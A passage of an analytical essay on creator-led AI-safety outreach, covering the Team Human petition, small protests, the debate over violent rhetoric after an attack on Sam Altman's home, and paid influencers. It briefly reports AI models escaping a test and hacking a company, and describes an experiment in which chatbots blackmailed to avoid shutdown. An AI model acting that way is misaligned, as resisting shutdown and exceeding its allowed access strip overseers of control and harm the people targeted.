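The camp's style also carried risks. The application form asked a crude question about sex with a cow, which Fernandez said was meant to show that the camp had no public relations department. At a party on the site, guests who were not in the programme waterboarded volunteers, which the organisers say they learned about only afterwards. Stories like these spread easily and reinforce the impression of a strange, closed group that outreach was supposed to dispel. CJ the X, a video essayist who mentored the creators, made a more serious criticism. CJ suspected that the camp could reach only those who already agreed unless it made a moral argument that ordinary people recognise, such as one about billionaires or family values.

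### Team Human

The largest creator campaign so far is Team Human, a petition for a global slowdown of AI through international agreements. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* lists creators with more than 300 million subscribers between them. Mark Rober, an engineer who makes science videos, has 83.1 million, and the animation channel Kurzgesagt has 25.6 million. The total counts subscriptions, so a person who follows five of the channels is counted five times. Several of the big channels, such as Preston's, which has Minecraft videos, probably have many viewers too young to vote.

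The signers agree on the demand but not on the reason for it:

- Joseph's Machines cites the AI models that escaped from a test in July 2026 and hacked a real company.
- Lindsay Nikole signed to protect the environment, and also worries about critical thinking and creativity.
- Jenny Hoyos wants to fight misinformation made by AI.

Only the first of these is close to the AI safety community's central fear. Kurzgesagt's makers may worry about extinction too, but they also have a living to protect, as the striking actors did. In an earlier video, quoted in duncan.dev's *Kurzgesagt’s take on AI slop*, they warned that if AI takes most of people's attention, "channels like ours will become unfeasible".

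Mixed motives needn't weaken a petition. Lawmakers see a single demand, and a slowdown would give people time to deal with both misinformation and runaway agents. But if a government offered to label AI videos and reduce data centres' water use, some of Team Human's signers would have much of what they wanted, and the campaign might lose them before AI had slowed down. Anton Leicht's worry that a broad movement would drop existential risk applies more to Team Human than to ControlAI's parliamentarians, who all signed a text that mentions extinction in its first sentence.

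The Center for AI Safety promised to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels in autumn 2026. In early October, the Team Human site did not show how many people had signed. If one subscription in a thousand led to a signature, the petition would have about 300,000, slightly fewer than Ekō had gathered without the YouTubers. A much higher figure would be the best evidence so far that creators can get their audiences to act.

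### Small crowds and violent words

Millions of views have not produced large protests about superintelligence. The Stop the AI Race march in San Francisco in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white, according to Transformer. One of the organisers, Michaël Trazzi, had been a Frame fellow. The turnout was small for a city with a long tradition of protest. Marching takes far more effort than watching, so this doesn't prove that the videos failed, but it does show that a large online audience doesn't necessarily lead to a large march.

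The Center for AI Safety had tried emotional outreach earlier, hiring John Sherman in May 2025 after his podcast on extinction gained more than 150,000 YouTube subscribers in 18 months. In *John Sherman Joins CAIS as Director of Public Engagement*, the center promised "emotionally resonant" video adverts, work with influencers and new podcasts that would appeal to humour and parental instinct. Sherman said in the piece that extinction meant "your family and everyone you know and love, slaughtered". The plan included most of what critics of dry argument recommend.

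The trial ended within weeks because of Sherman's podcast remark about burning down AI laboratories. The Center had been willing to publish "slaughtered" under its own name, but it would not accept language that seemed to invite violence against companies. Huxiu's critical Chinese essay *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* ("Who is making us anxious about AI?", 2026) reported that the Center returned to public outreach in June 2026 by advertising for a social media manager to "build the amplifier network" of creators who would spread its material. Working through many creators makes the Center less vulnerable to one person's past remarks, but it also has less control over what they say.

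By then, the Molotov cocktail attack on Sam Altman's home on 10 April 2026 had given people a concrete reason to fear violence. Police arrested the suspect outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in, and reportedly found a document in his backpack with the names and addresses of other AI executives. A Substack account in his name had discussed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Over about two years he had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server, under a name taken from the crusade against thinking machines in the novel *Dune*. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack".

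Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, was among the industry figures who blamed the inflammatory rhetoric of "doomers". Their argument has some merit, because someone who believes that a few companies are about to kill eight billion people may conclude that almost any act against them is justified. A speaker who repeats the premise can't be sure that every listener will reject that conclusion. OpenAI also benefits if its critics soften their language.

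Celia Ford argued in Transformer against the view that warnings of extinction lead to violence. Climate campaigners have described a threat to human survival for decades, and oil executives have not faced the attacks one would expect if such messages reliably made people violent. Ford thinks political organising gives angry people something better to do, and that the danger grows when a community raises the alarm without building a movement to channel the reaction. Some of the strangers who cheered the attack online seemed to be angry at billionaires. They had responded in much the same way in 2024 to the killing of a health insurance company's head, which was unrelated to fears of extinction.

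Both arguments have gaps. Climate change is gradual and thousands of companies contribute to it, whereas people who warn about superintelligence name a handful of firms and sometimes a date, which could make an attack seem more decisive. The suspect had also found a group that offers lawful protest, but if the allegations are true, that didn't stop him. The opposing argument is also weak, because one man among the millions who have heard the warning is very weak evidence that it makes people violent. An honest speaker can't stop describing a danger because someone might commit a crime in response, just as a doctor can't hide an epidemic for fear of attacks on foreigners. But speakers are responsible for what they add to the description. Those who talk of burning down laboratories add a target and a method, while those who clearly condemn violence and suggest a lawful next step make listeners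 less likely to choose a violent one.

### Paid voices and the charge of propaganda

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called Plz Don't Kill Us a "lifestyle grift fueled by unaccountable dark money", and David Sacks, the former White House AI chief, has blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. The accusation is that rich donors buy opinions and pass them off as a popular movement. When Transformer asked people at the camp about this, most were unconcerned. One said, "That does fit the technical definition." Another replied that artists have always needed funding and succeed only if audiences connect with them.

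Huxiu makes the charge in more detail. The German physicist and YouTuber Sabine Hossenfelder said in September 2026 that a lobbying firm had offered her a large sum to say that AI would destroy humanity. The firm wouldn't say who was paying. She said the script was already written and specified which papers to cite and how frightened to look. She turned the offer down. Her account is the only evidence for the story, but she gained nothing from the firm and had an obvious reason to keep quiet about other sponsorship offers.

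The essay's other main example is Protect What's Human, a campaign that the Future of Life Institute launched in February 2026 with a budget of up to $8 million for its first phase. The campaign bought adverts in five American states, including $1.2 million worth in North Carolina. Two of the adverts showed children on bicycles, a young man with a guitar, a farmer and a carpenter, with almost no technology. A public relations firm recruited builders, teachers, musicians and veterans to make videos for the campaign and paid them per video, however few followers they had. The campaign also quoted Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. Huxiu accepts that her grief is real but objects that a lobbying campaign used it for political influence. Garcia had sued the chatbot's maker and testified to Congress, so she was hardly just being used. There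 is a stronger case for criticising the use of paid teachers and builders, because viewers may think they are neighbours who decided to speak up by themselves.

Opponents of strict AI regulation also pay online creators. One such group, Build American AI, offered TikTok creators $5,000 for a video saying that safety rules would make America lose the technology race. It belongs to the same political network as Leading the Future, which claims to have raised more than $140 million. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, an investigation from November 2026, found more than 80 influencers who had probably received money to promote articles, most of them favourable to the industry and some attacking "AI doomers". Only three of the articles took a cautious view of AI. Hardly any of the influencers' posts disclosed a sponsor. The investigator inferred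 the payments from tracking codes in the links, which are good evidence but not proof. A watchdog group critical of AI companies publishes Model Republic.

Campaigns that fund creators are better defended by showing that the audience can learn about the funding and the speaker is free to disagree than by pointing out that the other side does the same. Green's audience could learn that ControlAI had sponsored the episode, and he still said publicly that he doubted its main claim. The creators in Berkeley could talk about anything they liked. The offer that Hossenfelder describes would have met neither condition. Merve Hickok, who runs a non-profit that works on AI policy and civil rights, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that money on both sides has polarised the field. Disclosure does not solve that problem.

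Unpaid messages can mislead too. Drew Spartz, whose YouTube channel Species has more than 300,000 subscribers, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video did poorly until he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", a reference to a detail further down in Anthropic's paper. It then reached 10 million views. In the blackmail test, two models chose blackmail in 96 percent of runs, but only after the researchers had removed nearly every other option. When the models faced neither a threat of shutdown nor a conflict of goals, the rate was zero. Nobody had to pay Spartz to pick the more frightening word, because it brought him more viewers. Scott Alexander's objection to rhetoric applies fully here, since the more alarming title did better and a viewer who later reads about the test conditions may feel cheated.

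### What the campaigns counted

Organisers have mostly published the figures that were easiest to collect. Signatures are the only form of action that any of them has reported in large numbers.

| Campaign | Reach reported | Action reported | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | None | About 134,000 signatures by June 2026 | Future of Life Institute |
| Petition for the Pro-Human AI Declaration | None | 340,000 signatures by September 2026 | Ekō |
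| ControlAI's two sponsored videos | 3.4 million views | None | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| Frame Fellowship | About 7 million views | 100+ sign-ups to fellows' communities | *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety* |
| Plz Don't Kill Us | Views of individual videos | None | Transformer |
| Team Human | 300 million subscriptions, but no views | Signatures, with no total in early October 2026 | Team Human |
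| Protect What's Human | None, only a budget | None | Huxiu |

ControlAI counts the letters its supporters send to politicians, but it hasn't said how many of those supporters came from the sponsored videos. One critic on the Effective Altruism Forum sees the same gap in AI in Context, a channel with millions of views that directs viewers to a newsletter rather than asking them to take political action.

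Team Human is in the best position to test which reasons persuade people to sign. It already asks American signers for a postcode so that it can send each signature to the right representative, and its creators have very different audiences and reasons for signing. If each creator had a separate link, the organisers could compare signatures per thousand views for Joseph's Machines, who talked about escaped models, and Lindsay Nikole, who talked about the environment. A fairer test would have the same creator present each reason to a randomly chosen group of viewers.
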